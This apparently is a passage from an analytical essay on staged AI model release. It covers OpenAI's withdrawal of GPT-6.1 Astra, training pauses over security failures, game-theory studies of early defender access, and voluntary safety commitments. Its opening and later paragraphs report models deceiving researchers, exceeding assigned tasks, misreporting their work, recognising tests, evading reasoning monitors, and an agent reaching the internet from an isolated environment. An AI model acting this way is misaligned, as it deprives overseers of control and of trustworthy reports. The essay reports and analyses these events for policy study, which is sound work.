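OpenAI planned to release an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but dropped the plan in late September. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that in internal tests the model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes a milder explanation from OpenAI, that the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

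GPT-6 Astra had dangerous abilities, but OpenAI judged that the model behaved well enough and that its safeguards would prevent severe harm. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how that model behaved. A rule based only on ability would have treated the two models the same way if both were Critical.

Another training pause also began in September, after an agent gained limited internet access from an environment that was supposed to have none. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after using teams of AI agents to look for ways out. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, but no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from the monitors. Business Standard adds that they found weaknesses in almost every remaining service with limited internet access.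 OpenAI now trains its most capable models with no internet access at all.

In late October, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that is also Critical, to all users on several paid plans and through the API. Help Net Security reports that Terra has the protections built for Astra. On 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. the-geek.ru's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) says paying users and API customers could use it from the first day.

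Neither release appears to have had a separate stage limited to some customers. OpenAI arguably had less to learn from such a stage because it had already tried the protections on GPT-6 Astra. But the new models may find different ways around the same protections, and general access gives OpenAI less time to discover them before the effects spread.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes mixed results from the system card, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra. The model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of its conduct, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading the monitoring of its reasoning. OpenAI said it held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model reported poorly to users. Version 6.2 may still be much better than 6.1 at reporting, but a comparison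 with GPT-6 Astra can't show that.

The settings an adopter chooses also affect reliability. On OpenAI's internal set of prompts designed to cause errors, GPT-6.1 Terra made errors on 16.7% of prompts at its low effort setting and 4.3% at its highest, so switching to a lower setting to save money needs a new test.

### When defenders get the model first

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, use game theory to study when a developer should give a model to defenders before everyone else. The players in their game are a developer, a defender who repairs software flaws, and an attacker who exploits them. The developer chooses between releasing the model publicly, giving the defender early access, and withholding it from both. The defender and attacker then compete for up to 48 weeks, taking one action a week.

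The attacker has to find a flaw and build a way to exploit it, while the defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a repair, and then wait about nine weeks for all users to install it. The attacker can also study a shipped repair to work out what the flaw was. Each step has a weekly chance of success, k, that depends on the player's AI model, so the step takes 1/k weeks on average.

The published estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 and the more capable Claude Mythos Preview give these average times for a single flaw, if the attacker finds it independently:

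| Who has which model | Attacker can exploit the flaw after | Defender ships a repair after |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving both players the better model speeds them both up, but the defender's lag grows from 1.5 weeks to 3.1 weeks. Giving the defender early access puts it 1.5 weeks ahead. Landolt and colleagues conclude that the gap between the two players' models matters more than how good the models are. In their calculations, replacing GPT-4o with Mythos Preview for both players made attacks more frequent and left the defender's welfare almost unchanged.

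The developer's payoff is the defender's welfare minus a penalty for each week the developer keeps the model from the attacker. Early access is therefore best when it gives the defender a useful lead and the penalty for waiting isn't too large. For the move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best early-access period was 24 weeks, which reduced the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with public release.

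### What the AI-generated estimates can support

The weekly chances of success are estimates from GPT-5.1. Landolt and colleagues had it play five security experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and base the estimates on benchmark results. They then drew 150 random sets of values around these estimates for each of four changes of model. Early access was the best choice in 80% to 95% of the draws, with the highest share for Mythos Preview.

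The 80% to 95% range is not the chance that early access is right in practice, because all five "experts" were the same model and could share its mistakes. Drawing more numbers doesn't correct a shared mistake. For example, if GPT-5.1 overestimates how fast organisations test repairs, the defender will look too fast in most of the draws.

The length of the window is even less certain. It was 24 weeks when the game had two flaws but 12 weeks when it had one. Landolt and colleagues kept the number of flaws small to make the calculation manageable. They also had no public data on the losses from a delay, so they tried a range of values. They say the model supports a strategy and not a precise duration, so the estimates can show how a head start could help but can't be used to set a release date.

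Anthropic used a similar strategy for Mythos Preview. Its Project Glasswing gave selected partners early access to look for flaws. Mozilla reportedly found and fixed 271 in Firefox before public release, about ten times as many as with Opus 4.6. Landolt and colleagues treat this as a natural case for their model. It shows that one capable organisation turned early access into repairs, but not how many attacks the delay prevented or whether a small hospital with no security team would have benefited.

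### Who can get a substitute

The Oracle's Gambit assumes that attackers stay one generation behind until the window closes, but they may steal the model or use a rival's. Commey builds a competing model around this possibility, in which withholding an AI system delays only people who can't get a similar capability elsewhere. If well-funded attackers find substitutes faster than ordinary defenders do, withholding can hurt the defenders more than the attackers.

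A window gives defenders a head start only if they have protection in place before it closes and before attackers find a substitute. With Commey's illustrative starting values, in which defenders need about five months on average and attackers about 13, a 168-day window succeeds about 58% of the time and a one-year window about 70%. If defenders need two years and attackers three months, a one-year window succeeds only 11% of the time, and extending it indefinitely barely helps.

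Commey cites AISI figures suggesting that substitutes may arrive quickly. In 2026, leading models with published weights performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, a range that includes the 168-day window. An equal benchmark score doesn't mean that a particular attacker has the model running, but it weakens the assumption of a full generation's lead.

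Commey also compares early access with publishing the weights. Published weights can help defenders whom the developer would never have selected, and built-in safeguards may deter casual misuse even though experts can remove them. Publishing weights with safeguards came out best in 44% of 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and early access for defenders came out best in 31%. These shares change considerably with the range of assumptions, so they don't establish which policy is better. They suggest, however, that a developer should tie early access to results, such as tested repairs and protected systems, and not just to a date.

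### How binding are the stages?

The stages at OpenAI and Anthropic are largely voluntary, and the companies can change the rules. In March 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had criticised a new account of the company's approach to safety. He thought it favoured releasing models unless there was indisputable evidence of immediate danger. That would put the burden of proof on those who want to wait, which is the reverse of staged adoption.

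In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026).

Suppose, using invented figures, that a four-week delay would prevent harm that a developer values at $200 million. The delay costs the developer $400 million in sales if its rival releases on time, but only $100 million if the rival also waits. Each developer will then wait if, and only if, it expects the other to. A rule to pause only when ahead makes sense for one company in this position, but if two equally advanced companies both adopt it, it won't require either of them to stop.

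Competition doesn't always favour early release. Commey points out that a developer can profit from keeping a model on its own servers and charging customers to use it, and might therefore restrict access more than is good for society. Another developer, trying to attract users, might publish weights too early while other people are harmed by misuse.

The best evidence that voluntary gates have some effect is that OpenAI delayed its models even though it lost research time and probably sales by doing so. It held up parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, stopped some of its training twice, and gave up a planned flagship release while competing closely with Anthropic for business customers.

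The evidence that they would hold under more pressure is weaker. The training pauses followed security failures and lasted about two weeks each, and the replacement for GPT-6.1 Astra arrived within two months. After the Hugging Face incident, another public failure might have harmed OpenAI more than a short delay, so it may also have had a commercial reason to be cautious. OpenAI also set the standard and decided whether its own models had met it, which the housing office would not let its project team do.

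Outside evaluators could check such decisions. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let them work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. There is some evidence that outsiders find things insiders miss. In October, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

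Evaluators who find a fault can't necessarily stop a release. Those who can't need at least to see the results before the release decision and to be free to publish their conclusions without the company's approval. METR did not have that freedom for its earlier post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Evaluators could then report on models that a company released after loosening a release requirement. Outsiders can't otherwise count these cases, because quietly lowered standards don't make the news as delayed launches often do.
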